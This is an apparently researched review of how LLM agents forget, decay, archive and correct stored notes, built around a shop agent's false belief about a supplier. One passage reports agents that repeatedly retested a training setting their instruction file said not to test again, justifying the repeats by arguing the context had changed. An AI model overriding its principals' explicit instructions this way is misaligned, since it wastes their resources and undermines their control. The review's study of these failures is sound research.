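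Vinayaka advises deleting only after a trial on similar questions has shown that deletion helps, and otherwise keeping everything without labels. In a simulation of that policy, the software used half of the 204 questions to choose between deleting and keeping everything at each of six error rates. Averaged across those rates, it then got 65.5% of the other half right, compared with 64.1% if it always deleted and 56.9% if it never did. Always deleting scored nearly as high partly because half of the error rates were 20% or less. The trial requires questions with known answers, which the owner of a shop agent may not have.

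### Decay as a way of labelling notes

A decay rule in effect labels a note as expired when it is old or unused. The closest rule in Vinayaka's study groups statements about the same subject, orders them by date, and recognises phrases about expiry. It got 81% of the labels right. When the software deleted statements based on these labels, GPT-4o-mini gained nothing, Haiku gained 1.3 points and Sonnet gained 2.6. GPT-4o-mini had gained 7.4 points when the labels were about as accurate but the errors were random.

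The rule failed mainly when a fact changed and then changed back. It treated the final statement as a repeat of the first and ignored it, so the value in between looked current. Decay would handle that case better if the agent wrote a new note each time, but decay wouldn't detect that two notes were about the same subject.

Vinayaka found a related failure on a published test of selective forgetting. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) defines selective forgetting as an agent's ability to detect contradictions between old and new information and resolve them in favour of the new. In one task, the agent reads a numbered list of facts in which later entries replace earlier ones. Keeping only the latest entry on each subject raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 36% to 80% on questions about a single fact, but lowered it from 9% to 4% on questions that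 combine several facts. The software had grouped facts about different things together and deleted all but the newest, although the older ones were still true.

Better grouping turned this loss into a gain, from 14% to 28%. However, Vinayaka had refined the prompts on the same questions, and a new trial on longer texts was inconclusive, with accuracy of 20% when the model saw everything and 23% after deletion. The earlier failure still illustrates what an age rule does, because decay in effect treats the entire store as one group and removes the oldest notes.

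If Vinayaka's break-even point of 18% applies to decay, a needed fact has to be available at least 82% of the time. By the availability formula, wL must then be at least 4.6. With a 10-day lifetime, the agent would have to observe the fact about every two days, which is more often than most allergies or tax rules come up.

The real limit is probably stricter for many memory stores, because Vinayaka's questions contained many outdated statements, so deletion had a lot of room to improve the answers. When nothing had changed, GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly from all the statements. Deletion with perfect labels couldn't improve on that, and deletion with the worst labels lowered accuracy by 29.4 points.

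Two differences favour decay. Decay by age tends to remove the outdated version of a fact first, so it makes fewer mistakes on these notes than random labels would. More importantly for false beliefs, Vinayaka's false keeps were stale notes, and the current fact usually stood next to them. A note that was false from the start may have no correct version in the store. Nothing then shows the model that the note is wrong, and keeping it could do more harm than Vinayaka's false keeps did. So the finding that false drops do more harm than false keeps is good evidence about outdated facts, but only weak evidence about mistakes like the note on Friday shipments.

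### A different rate for each kind of fact

An agent can lose fewer true notes by letting only facts that soon go out of date fade quickly. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from western scrub jays, which hide worms and peanuts. The birds go back for the worms after a short delay, but after a long one, when the worms have rotted, they go for the peanuts.

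Their system, ScrubJay-MEM, has a language model classify each new note and estimate two numbers for it. The perishability π runs from near 0 for stable facts to 1 for fleeting ones, and the horizon τ is the period over which the note should stay useful. The note's usefulness at age t is

U = V × exp(−π × t / τ)

where V is its starting value. U is one of four terms in the retrieval score, along with the match in content, the match in context and the note's links to other notes. At the end of a session, the system deletes notes whose usefulness has dropped below 0.05, unless they are well connected to others.

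If the language model's classification fails, a keyword rule assigns standard values instead. The table shows how long a note with a starting value of 1 would last with those values.

| Kind of note | π | τ | Time until U falls below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeting, such as today's meeting time | 0.9 | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Tied to a task | 0.6 | 24 hours | 5 days |
| How to do something | 0.3 | 10 days | 100 days |
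| Stable fact | 0.1 | 45 days | 3.7 years |

This is a big improvement for facts the agent rarely observes. An agent that observes a stable fact every 100 days would have a note of it 93% of the time, compared with 9% under a 10-day rule.

How long a true note survives depends on how it is classified. The keyword rule treats any note containing the word "immediate" as fleeting, so "The user had an immediate reaction to penicillin" would fall below the threshold after seven hours. The language model would presumably do better, but Bhandari and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could silently drop medical, financial or safety-critical facts that it has mislabelled. They recommend an explicit policy for sensitive notes, so that the classifier can't delete them on its own.

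Type-specific decay rates also preserve false notes of the same type. The false note "Supplier B does not ship on Fridays" looks like a stable fact about a supplier, so it would also last for years. In the earlier branching model, a false note that lasted that long could produce new notes many times.

There is little evidence that the decay rates help. Bhandari and colleagues wrote a test of 1,320 questions about four kinds of facts, asked 0 to 60 sessions after the agent stored the facts. Their main measure, the generalization gap, compares accuracy after 8 to 12 sessions with accuracy after shorter and longer delays. ScrubJay-MEM scored +0.108, about 5.7 times the +0.019 scored by a version without decay. They conclude that decay lets the system handle delays it wasn't calibrated for.

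That conclusion doesn't seem safe. They read a positive score as good, but by their printed formula,

accuracy at the shorter delay + accuracy at the longer delay − 2 × accuracy at the middle delay,

a positive score means that accuracy in the middle is lower than the average of the other two. Even if the sign is just a misprint, a control that answered at random scored +0.071, and a language model with no memory scored +0.181, the highest of all. It's hard to see a high score as a sign of good memory.

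ScrubJay-MEM's answers were both factually correct and right about whether the fact still held 37.1% of the time with decay and 35.8% without it, a small difference from a single run. A system that retrieved notes and told a language model how old they were and which kinds of facts go out of date scored 67.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because ScrubJay-MEM returned the text of a note instead of composing an answer. Still, it suggests that a capable model can make good use of a note's age if the note is still available.

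In the test, ScrubJay-MEM did better than a plain search without decay on perishable facts but worse on stable ones, such as a person's occupation.

On a published test about the order of events in long stories, ScrubJay-MEM's advantage depended on the language model. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 61.6 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, ahead of Mem0 (58.9) and the best plain search (58.5). With the larger Qwen3-30B, it tied Mem0 at 72.8, behind the best plain search at 78.7. The stronger model apparently needed less help from the memory system.

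On the fact-consolidation task that Vinayaka also used, ScrubJay-MEM scored 7.6 on questions about a single fact, while plain search scored 22.4. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the low score to decay suppressing facts the task required. That may be right, but they report no score on this task for ScrubJay-MEM without decay, and Mem0 scored even lower, at 1.7. Vinayaka got a large improvement on the same kind of question by comparing entries and keeping the latest on each subject, so forgetting can help with this task if the software chooses what to forget by subject.

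### Evidence that forgetting costs little

By contrast, Xiong and colleagues' EHRAgent did about as well after losing most of its notes to disuse. But those notes were examples of past work, and one good example can often replace another, while no other note can replace one that records an allergy.

In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) compared ways of forgetting in simulations with 15 agents that met socially, worked on projects, learned and handled crises. Their memories could hold between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, and when a memory was full, a rule determined what to remove. In a review of the field, Lam and colleagues cite this study as showing that limited memories can preserve coherence and privacy without sacrificing functionality.

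The detailed results don't really support the abstract's claim that a hybrid of several rules scores best, at about 0.911. In those results, the hybrid scores 0.589 and comes last of the five rules listed, behind random deletion.

| Rule for what to remove | Coherence of conversations | Goals completed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random notes | 0.667 | 7.8% | 0.635 |
| Oldest notes | 0.529 | 6.1% | 0.602 |
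| Notes with the least estimated value for their length | 0.604 | 7.1% | 0.601 |
| Notes unused for longest | 0.501 | 5.8% | 0.590 |
| Hybrid | 0.590 | 6.9% | 0.589 |

The agents completed so few of their goals under every forgetting rule that forgetting could hardly have lowered their success rate further. They scored close to 100% on remembering facts about each other, but that measure counts only the facts they mentioned, so an agent that forgot everything and kept quiet would not be penalized. The study also had no condition in which agents kept all their memories, so it can compare ways of forgetting but can't measure how much harm forgetting does.

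The two decay rules, which remove notes by age or disuse, did worst in the comparison on coherence and goals, and random deletion did best. Alqithami suggests that rules based on time often remove short episodes that connect one part of a story to the next. Random deletion leaves some of the old notes that an age rule would remove.

Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, did compare forgetting with keeping everything. Their system turns conversations into a network of people, places, events and preferences, each of which is a node. The score that decides whether a node stays is

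0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency of use + 0.20 × number of links + 0.20 × newness

Recency halves every 90 days from the last time the system used the node, and newness halves every 1,000 turns of conversation. Three of the four terms are thus ordinary decay by age or use, and the fourth protects nodes with many connections.

They built one network from the conversations behind 500 test questions and removed every node that scored below 0.10, which deleted 9.8% of the 27,021 nodes. Overlap with the correct answers barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.293. The share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%. That drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6.

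This is the best evidence here that an agent can forget a little without losing much true information. But it covers only one cautious round of deletion, which a system in use would repeat every 400 turns. The agent had also failed 70% of the questions before any deletion, so it could only lose correct answers on the other 30%. Its correct answers fell from 150 to 142. If each of the 150 had depended on exactly one node, deleting 9.8% of nodes at random would have lost about 15 of them. The rule may therefore be better than chance at picking unneeded nodes, but this calculation is rough. The first experiment Rusu and colleagues would add is a comparison with random deletion.

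Averages like these also obscure the most important losses. If an agent gets one of 500 questions wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, even if that question is about a drug allergy. FadeMem kept 82.1% of critical facts, but forgetting an allergy would lower that figure no more than forgetting a taste in music. A fair test would weight each missing fact by the harm its loss could cause, and none of these studies does.

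### Does the agent notice the gap?

A missing note does much less harm if the agent realises that it doesn't know and asks. If it guesses wrong, decay has replaced a true belief with a false one, and the agent may then write the false one down.

Guessing is common when a model's memory is in its parameters. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a model for each of eight simulated users, so that the model could answer questions about that user's history without notes. After each session, they trained the add-on further on the new material. They repeated old questions after 20, 40 and up to 100 more sessions, and a second model classified each answer as right, wrong or an omission.

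| Sessions since the question was first asked | Right | Wrong | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 33.0% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 39.0% | 49.8% | 11.2% |
| 40 | 36.0% | 53.7% | 10.3% |
| 60 | 33.6% | 57.2% | 9.3% |
| 80 | 32.4% | 54.7% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 32.6% | 51.7% | 15.7% |

Over 100 sessions, wrong answers rose by 18.7 points and omissions by 8.6, so wrong answers accounted for about two thirds of the lost knowledge. The last row includes only 178 questions, compared with 1,438 in the first, but most of the change had already happened after 20 sessions.

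The model could still decline to answer questions about things the user had never mentioned. It was right on 81.7% of these questions at first and 88.1% after 100 sessions. It had learned to decline from training examples in which the correct answer was a refusal. When Fang and colleagues left those examples out, its score on such questions fell from 88% to about 1%. But the habit of declining didn't extend to facts that the model had once known and since forgotten.

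A note store has an advantage here, because the model can look through the notes it retrieved and see that none of them answers the question. With a text store, the same model correctly declined 89.1% of questions about unrecorded facts, compared with 81.7% for the trained add-on. The add-on sometimes invented details such as a salary or a body weight, and gave different ones when asked again. (Fang and colleagues think about a fifth of the answers judged as inventions were really refusals that the judge marked wrongly.)

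The tests by Zhu and colleagues are more encouraging still. The assistant asked the user for the missing fact in 196 of 198 failures, and it never made up a different drug or contact. These tests used a shortened cache, but an agent whose note has faded is in a similar position, since the information is absent from what the model can read.

Storing memories as text doesn't guarantee that a model will admit when it doesn't know something, though. In a second test by Fang and colleagues, on conversations from LoCoMo, the model handled only 2.5% to 10.6% of unanswerable questions correctly, whether it used the add-on or the text memories. Those questions are deliberately misleading, and the notes presumably contained something close enough to an answer that the model used it. Decay can cause the same problem. If the current address fades and an old one survives because the agent kept reading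 it, the model has no sign that anything is missing.

Fang and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by having the system check each answer against the text store and write a new answer if the notes didn't support it. This raised the score on the misleading questions to 73.1%. Such a check stops guesses, but it can't restore a fact that decay has deleted from the store. Their text store didn't delete notes because of age, so none of these results measures how often an agent guesses after decay has removed a note.

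An agent that acts on its own may also never ask for the missing information. In the studies above, somebody asked the model a question, which drew attention to what was missing. When the shop orders from supplier C, nobody asks whether there is a rule about tax numbers. The agent fills in the order form as usual, and the supplier rejects it. This failure is annoying but visible, so the agent can learn the rule again. If the lost note is about a penicillin allergy, the first sign that it is missing could be an allergic reaction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an assistant with no record of any allergies should say so and ask whether that is right, which works even if the user has forgotten mentioning one.

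## Lost records that an error occurred

An agent that forgets a tax rule or someone's allergy can often relearn it by asking or by making a mistake. A record that an error was corrected is harder to replace because it describes a single past event. It also often fades sooner than other notes, because the agent has little use for it once the error has stopped.

### Why corrections go unused

Suppose the shop's owner finds the payment error, and the agent replaces the Friday note with a correction record that lists the payment error as the cause. The derived note "supplier B is unreliable" stays because nobody thinks of it.

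The agent has no reason to use the correction while orders go through, but the general note is relevant whenever it chooses a supplier. If the system deletes notes that haven't contributed to a decision for 60 days, it will delete the correction and keep the general note. When another payment fails on a Friday, the agent sees a failed order and finds a note calling supplier B unreliable. It infers the Friday rule again, and the rule now looks better supported than before because it agrees with an existing note.

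Whether a correction lasts depends largely on what counts as using it. MemoryBank renews every note it recalls, so any order for mugs might retrieve the correction and renew it. Oblivion renews only notes that contributed to an answer, which is more sensible in most respects but makes corrections more likely to fade.

A simple model shows when this matters most. Suppose payments fail at random, on average f times a day, and the owner explains the cause each time, creating a correction that lasts L days (here, 60). The chance that no correction is left at the next failure is e^(−fL), so the agent repeats its mistake on average f × e^(−fL) times a day.

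| Average time between failures | Failures a year | Chance that the correction is gone | Repeated mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 36.5 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 37% | 2.2 |
| 200 days | 1.8 | 74% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 days | 0.4 | 94% | 0.3 |

An agent repeats a mistake most often when the problem returns about as often as corrections expire. When a problem is frequent, each occurrence renews the correction before it expires. The agent has nearly always lost the correction by the time a very rare problem returns, which may still be acceptable if the mistake does little harm.

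Scoring notes by their results doesn't necessarily protect corrections either. *BrainMem* (2026) describes a memory for agents that plan physical tasks, in which each guideline has the score

0.7 × (successes / uses) + 0.3 × min(successes / 10, 1)

A warning that succeeded both times the agent used it scores 0.76. A guideline with 14 successes in 20 uses scores 0.79, so when space runs out the system would delete the warning first, although it has never failed. The system exempts some reliable guidelines from deletion, but only after at least five successes. *Darwinian Memory* (2026), designed for agents that operate apps and websites, penalises dormant memories and lengthens a memory's half-life as the agent reuses it. A grace period protects new memories, which helps a recent correction but not an old one.

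Storing warnings apart from popular routines keeps the two from competing. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) keeps lessons from failures and successes in separate pools, and a language model revises each pool independently. The pools have a size limit, so warnings still compete with each other.

### People forget corrections too

Psychologists have measured a similar relapse in people. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 612 people rated common false claims, such as that mercury in vaccines causes harm. About two thirds of them then read corrections with explanations and sources. This group believed 11.7% of the false claims right after the corrections and 27.4% a month later.

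The increase came mainly from cases in which people believed a claim and misremembered the researchers as having called it true, which rose from 4.1% to 15.6%. Cases in which they remembered the correction but believed the claim anyway stayed at 6% to 7%. Forgetting therefore seems the more likely cause of the relapse, but these figures don't prove it, since someone who has come to believe a claim again might then misremember the correction.

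*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) found the same link within individuals. Belief in a false headline stayed low while a person confidently recognised that it had been corrected, and mostly returned toward its original level when they no longer did. Corrections that showed the false and true details together worked best over a week and over a month. People also spent longer looking at those corrections, which may explain some of the advantage.

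For an agent, this suggests writing the false claim, the true one and the reason for the correction in a single note. Parts of the same note fade together, so the agent won't lose the correction while keeping the false claim, as it could if they were stored separately. The combined note would also match the searches that used to retrieve the false one. But the agent could still infer the false claim again once the note is gone.

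### Repeating a known mistake

The clearest measurements of agents repeating mistakes after losing the record of them come from agents that overwrite their memory during a single task. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of web-browsing agent. One rewrote its whole memory at every step. The other, also called AMBER, added an entry at every step and could not change earlier ones.

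Sometimes an agent tried an invalid action and got an error message explaining the problem. The table shows how often the rewritten memory still contained this feedback in later steps.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback still in memory | 100% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

In one task on a map website, both agents tried a "clear" command that didn't exist, and both recorded the error. The next rewrite of one agent's memory erased the record, and that agent then issued the command repeatedly, while the other agent, AMBER, never tried it again.

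On average, the rewriting agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times and AMBER 1.29 times. The gap was larger for six or more repeats, which followed 15.4% of rejections for the rewriting agent and 3.3% for AMBER. The agents were trained separately, so memory may not explain the whole difference, and no rule based on age was involved. Still, the comparison is a good indication of what can happen when an agent loses the record of an error while it is still likely to repeat it.

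AMBER's 1.29 is also rather high for an agent that had the error message in its memory the whole time. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Amazon, where agents ran more than 220 machine-learning experiments over twelve weeks for a book recommendation system. The agents' instruction file stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and should not be tested again. They tested it at least six times, and justified such repeats by arguing that the context was different.

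Chandran and colleagues call this "agent memory decay," but here the record was intact, so keeping a correction isn't enough if the agent can persuade itself to ignore it. They believe the file made repeats less frequent, though they give no count for agents without it. In their other system, where each experiment took 9 to 19 hours, the agents used about five experiments to test ideas already recorded as failures.

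Records of failure can still improve an agent's work. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory of short lessons that a language model writes after each task, drawing a strategy from a success or a pitfall to avoid from a failure. They tested the effect of including failures in the memory by having Gemini 2.5 Flash do shopping tasks on a simulated website. Without any memory, the agent solved 39.0% of the tasks.

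| Memory system | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse, which stores records of whole tasks | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM, which stores routines | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank, which stores lessons | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Adding failed tasks to memory raised ReasoningBank's score by 3.2 points, or about six tasks, but lowered AWM's. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that failures are useful if the system turns them into lessons. This makes sense, because an agent given the raw record of a failed task might copy it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the difference comes from so few tasks.

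A language model, not an outside source, judged which tasks had failed. It was right 72.7% of the time, so some of the "pitfalls" must have come from tasks that had gone well. In simulations that varied the judge's accuracy, the agent's success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy.

ReasoningBank adds lessons without deleting any, so these results don't show how quickly the benefit would disappear if the lessons faded. A lesson from a failed task is also not quite a correction record. The failed Friday order could have produced the lesson "don't order from supplier B on Fridays," which restates the false belief. To correct that belief, the shop needed somebody to find out why the order had failed.

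### Losing the trail to derived notes

Whoever cleans up the memory can also use a correction to decide where to look. If the owner knows that the Friday rule was false, they have reason to search for conclusions the agent drew from it. Without the correction, a conclusion such as "supplier B is unreliable" looks like any other note.

Finding the conclusions drawn from an error can matter more than removing the original error. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent wrote new skills based on its old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. That repair relied on perfect knowledge of which skills were derived from which, information that an ordinary memory store doesn't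 contain.

Correcting an agent in conversation works less well than editing its stored notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether a user's claim, once an agent has accepted and stored it, misleads the agent in a later conversation. With one agent framework, the failure rate was 36.3% without any correction, 33.6% after the user retracted the claim in conversation, and 30.3% after the user had the agent edit its notes. With another, the rates were 37.9%, 35.1% and 31.6%.

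A system can record the trail when the agent writes a note. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions of the facts it is based on. If a newer version of one of those facts appears, the system withdraws the verdict until the agent has checked it again. In the shop, a corrected version of the Friday note would trigger a check of "supplier B is unreliable." But if the Friday note fades, no newer version appears to trigger the check. The system also misses the check if the field leaves out a fact the verdict is based on, and it makes needless checks if the field lists facts that don't matter to the verdict.

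*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a more thorough repair. When someone deletes a record, the system also retires every summary that lists the record among its sources. If a summary drew on other records too, the system rebuilds it from those. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that some repaired notes depend on others and can't go back into use until those are ready. Both approaches require the system to keep the links between notes after the notes are gone.

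The trail also helps an agent judge how much support a belief has. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) deals with notes that multiply because an agent keeps retrieving a memory and writing it back. Its remedy is to group notes from the same source and select one to represent them. The shop's notes about supplier B would then count as one failed order instead of several pieces of evidence.

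### Deletion markers in databases

Distributed databases have a well-understood version of this problem. According to the documentation page *Tombstones*, Apache Cassandra may store copies of the same data on several machines. When a user deletes something, the database writes a dated marker called a tombstone so that the machines ignore older values.

If a machine is offline during the deletion, it still has the old data when it comes back. As long as the tombstone exists, the machine can receive it and the data stays deleted. If the tombstone has expired, the other machines have no record of the deletion, so they treat the old data as new and copy it back. In Cassandra, such data is called a zombie. Tombstones last ten days by default, and an optional setting keeps them until a repair has made the copies match.

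The correction record is like the tombstone, and the derived note is like the machine that missed the deletion. A rule modeled on the optional setting may work better than a fixed lifetime. It would keep the correction at least until someone has checked every note derived from the error.

False beliefs are harder to remove from an agent's memory than deleted data is to remove from a database. Cassandra can match copies exactly, but "supplier B is unreliable" has few words in common with the Friday note. An agent can also infer the same false rule again from the next failed payment, whereas a database doesn't infer data. A correction may therefore need to last as long as the cause of the mistake does, even after every derived note is gone.

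### What an investigator needs

Suppose a shop's payments fail three times in a year, and each correction fades from the agent's memory before the next failure. Each time, the owner explains the cause and the agent writes it down as if the failure were the first. Nothing in the memory shows that the payment problem is recurring, so nobody fixes it.

Bank statements and order logs would still list the failed payments, but they would not show why the agent had stopped placing Friday orders, which notes it had relied on, or when somebody had told it that it was wrong. Anyone investigating why the shop overpaid for mugs in the spring needs that history, as does anyone deciding whether the agent can keep placing orders by itself.

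Lin and colleagues recommend keeping records of where each note came from, logs of every change, and snapshots of the whole store. A snapshot lets the owner return the memory to an earlier state without knowing how the notes are related, but restoring it also erases everything true that the agent has learned since. A log can show which change introduced the error. Lin and colleagues also warn that choosing which notes to keep by recency or frequency of use can preserve an attacker's notes while discarding legitimate ones, which would make an attack harder to investigate.

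### RD-Forget: keep everything, use some of it

The most direct way to prevent these losses is to stop deleting records. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) introduces RD-Forget, a system that keeps every observation in an archive and selects which facts may influence the answer to each question.

In Li and Li's example, a person named Mira used to work at Acme and now works at Beryl. The record of her old job could mislead a model that is asked where she works now. Deleting the record would make that question easier, but the model could no longer answer where she worked before.

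For each question, RD-Forget works as follows:

1. A language model, the curator, reads the question and the archive. It extracts the relevant facts, and assigns each one to a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope, such as Mira's current employer.
2. If an older fact has the same slot as a current one, the system marks the older fact as superseded and links it to its replacement.
3. Questions about the present exclude superseded facts. Questions about the past, or about how something changed, can bring them back.
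4. A language model ranks the permitted facts, and the system adds them in that order until it reaches a limit of 2,048 tokens. A model then answers from this selection.

The slots prevent a new fact from suppressing an unrelated old one. Beryl's location may be an older fact than Mira's new job, and a rule that removes facts by age might have removed it. Because it has a different slot, it stays available for the question "In which city does Mira work?"

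The name refers to rate–distortion theory, the study of how much accuracy is lost when information has to fit into a limited space. Li and Li define the ideal selection Z as the set of facts that minimises the answer's expected error while keeping the facts' total length within the limit. The system only approximates this because it adds facts one at a time and doesn't compare whole selections.

RD-Forget was tested on 264 questions: 86 about a long conversation, 78 about facts that had changed, and 100 that required combining several facts from a list with updates. With four language models, it scored higher on all three sets than ReasoningBank and ACE, a system that keeps an evolving playbook. ReasoningBank is designed to learn strategies for tasks, so it isn't a very demanding comparison on questions like these.

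The tests with parts of the system switched off are more informative. They used the model GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Version | Long conversation | Changed facts | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.86% | 93.59% | 74.00% |
| Without forgetting | 68.60% | 60.26% | 51.00% |
| Old entries cannot be called back | 88.37% | 91.03% | 65.00% |
| Without shared slots | 86.05% | 89.74% | 64.00% |
| Curator doesn't see the question | 77.91% | 82.05% | 56.00% |

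Without forgetting, replaced facts stayed active and accuracy fell by 23 to 33 points. An agent that keeps everything therefore has to control which memories it uses. Outdated statements also caused harm in experiments by Vinayaka and by Poikarayil and colleagues.

It is less clear that the outdated facts alone caused such a large drop. The version without shared slots also left older, conflicting facts active, but it lost only 4 to 10 points. Li and Li note that switching off a part can change which facts the curator extracts, so the version without forgetting may have differed in more than one way.

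The loss was smaller when the system could not call back old entries, at three questions out of 86, two out of 78 and nine out of 100. The full system's scores differed by up to three points between two runs, so only the nine-question loss stands out. The curator in this version could also still read the entire archive and extract old facts directly. Nobody has tested RD-Forget with the old observations actually deleted, which would show how much the archive contributes.

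Hiding the question from the curator lowered performance by 12 to 18 points. The curator then had to predict what would matter, as a decay rule does whenever it deletes something.

### What an archive can't fix

RD-Forget would handle much of the supplier case well. A year later, the archive would still contain the failed order and the owner's explanation. Because nothing has replaced the explanation, it would remain an active fact, and the curator could find it when the next payment failed. The note "supplier B is unreliable" would survive only if the agent archived its own conclusions as well as its observations.

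But the system marks a fact as superseded only when it has an explicit replacement in the same slot. "Supplier B ships on Fridays" could replace the Friday rule. The owner's explanation is about why an order failed, so it might go into a different slot and leave the rule active. The curator can also list a claim as replaced when no active replacement exists. The system then leaves the claim out of the selection without recording a link to any correction.

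RD-Forget would keep an unnoticed error available indefinitely because the error has no replacement, whereas decay might have removed it by accident. The archive therefore works well against the loss of corrections but does not help with undiscovered mistakes.

None of the tests checked whether an agent avoids repeating an error. Li and Li ran a second set of tests that included questions about contradictions and changing preferences, and RD-Forget again performed best with all four models. However, the system recognised questions about the past using both their wording and labels from the benchmark, and a shop agent facing a failed order would not have those labels.

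The stored text also grows without limit. It takes up little space, but reading it takes a lot of compute, and the limit of 2,048 tokens applies only to the final selection. If the shop recorded 2,000 tokens of observations a day (an invented figure), the curator would have 730,000 tokens to read after a year. A search could narrow this down first, but it might miss the one explanation that mattered.

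An agent can keep an archive without rereading it for every question. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that permanently keeps every version of a belief and uses changeable tags to mark the active one. Normal retrieval skips outdated versions, but a person or agent can ask for them. This takes less computation than rereading the archive, though someone or something still has to decide that a belief is outdated.

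Privacy is the strongest reason to delete something permanently. If a user asks a company to erase a medical detail, hiding it from ordinary answers isn't enough. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) shows how far such a detail can spread even when nobody archives it deliberately. In one test, a memory system wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleted text can also remain in backups and unused parts of a database. Version 2.2.1 of the memory system Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

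That table would help someone investigating an error, but someone who had asked for erasure would not want it kept. Corrections make this conflict worse because the most effective ones repeat the false claim. "The user does not have epilepsy; the agent confused two patients" prevents a dangerous mistake, but it also preserves a sensitive claim about the user and a hint about the other patient. After an erasure request, a company could keep only the date, the cause and the identifiers of the affected notes. This would help an investigator trace the error, but the agent could no longer use the record to see which claim to avoid.

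## Letting trust in a note fade instead of deleting it

An archive preserves corrections, but it also keeps undiscovered mistakes in use. Ordinary decay can remove those mistakes, along with much that is true. A system can reduce both problems by keeping every note and letting only its trust score fade, so that the system checks old notes instead of deleting them.

It could work like this:

1. When the agent writes a note, the system stores the text, a link to the evidence and a starting trust score between 0 and 1.
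2. The score falls with the time since the agent or a person last checked the note. Reading the note doesn't change the score.
3. If a task depends on a note whose score is below some threshold, the agent first checks the note against its source or against the world.
4. If the note passes, its score goes back up and the clock restarts. If it fails, the system marks it as wrong, keeps the text, and adds a correction record.

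If any reading of a note renews it, the false beliefs an agent uses most are the ones that last. With fading trust, the agent is most likely to check those beliefs, because it checks a note only when a task depends on it.

Gu proposes a rule of this kind, which ranks a note lower the longer it goes unverified. The system would decide how much to trust a note when retrieving it, not when storing it. Gu also argues against agents that keep no notes and search afresh every time, because they discard the results of earlier checks. The paper contains no experiment on this point, and few systems seem to judge notes at retrieval. *Always-On Agents* describes checking a memory before use as "barely a stage at all" in the research it surveys.

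### The Friday note under both rules

Suppose that trust in a new, unchecked note starts at 0.8 and halves every 30 days. The agent has to check any note with trust below 0.5 before acting on it. These figures are invented. The table tracks the false note that supplier B does not ship on Fridays.

| Day | Event | Decay, renewed by reading | Fading trust, renewed by a passed check |
|---|---|---|---|
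| 0 (Friday) | The order fails and the agent writes the note | Full strength | Trust is 0.80 |
| 6 (Thursday) | The agent reads the note, orders mugs and receives them | Back to full strength | Trust is 0.70 |
| 28 (Friday) | A customer needs something urgently | The agent reads the note, which renews it, and buys elsewhere | Trust is 0.42, so the agent asks supplier B, learns that it ships on Fridays, and orders |

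The starting score matters a lot here because the note was already false when it was written. If the system had counted writing the note as a check and started trust at 1, trust would still have been 0.52 on day 28, and the agent would have bought elsewhere.

What the agent checks also matters. If it looks only at the source record, it finds an order that did fail on a Friday and might accept the note. But one failed order doesn't establish that supplier B never ships on Fridays. The agent can test that claim by asking the supplier.

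After a failed check, the agent should also re-evaluate the derived note that supplier B is unreliable. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that uses links between notes to re-evaluate notes related to an invalid one, while preserving the history. It assumes the links already exist, so it doesn't show how to find them in an ordinary note store.

This rule handles the true note about supplier C's tax number better than deletion does. After half a year without a check, trust in the note is about 0.01, but the agent still has the text and can compare it with supplier C's order form. The correction record about the failed payment describes a past event, which can't go out of date, so there is no reason to let trust in it fade.

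### A test in a changing world

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing this idea. In it, an agent was given 26 notes about a simulated world in which paths close, settings change and prices move without announcement. The agent could spend a limited number of actions checking its notes. With no checks, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on a note that had become false.

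ERRAND, their system, estimates the probability q that a note is out of date. If a check has just confirmed the note, then t days later

q = q∞ × (1 − e^(−κt)), with κ = λ + μ and q∞ = λ/κ

where λ is the rate at which such facts stop being true and μ is the rate at which they become true again. If λ is 0.01 a day and μ is 0.03, the probability is 17% after 30 days and never exceeds 25%. Trust in a note therefore falls towards a floor that depends on the kind of fact, not towards zero.

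The system then estimates what a check is worth:

value of a check = the smaller of q × ℓ and (1 − q) × g

Here ℓ is the loss from acting on an outdated note and g is the loss from ignoring a good one. If ℓ is $10 and g is $2, a check is worth $0.20 when q is 2%, about $1.67 when q is 17%, and $0.10 when q is 95%. A check is worth most when the agent could reasonably either use the note or ignore it. ERRAND also accounts for how often the agent uses the note, how long the answer will stay useful, and how many actions the check takes.

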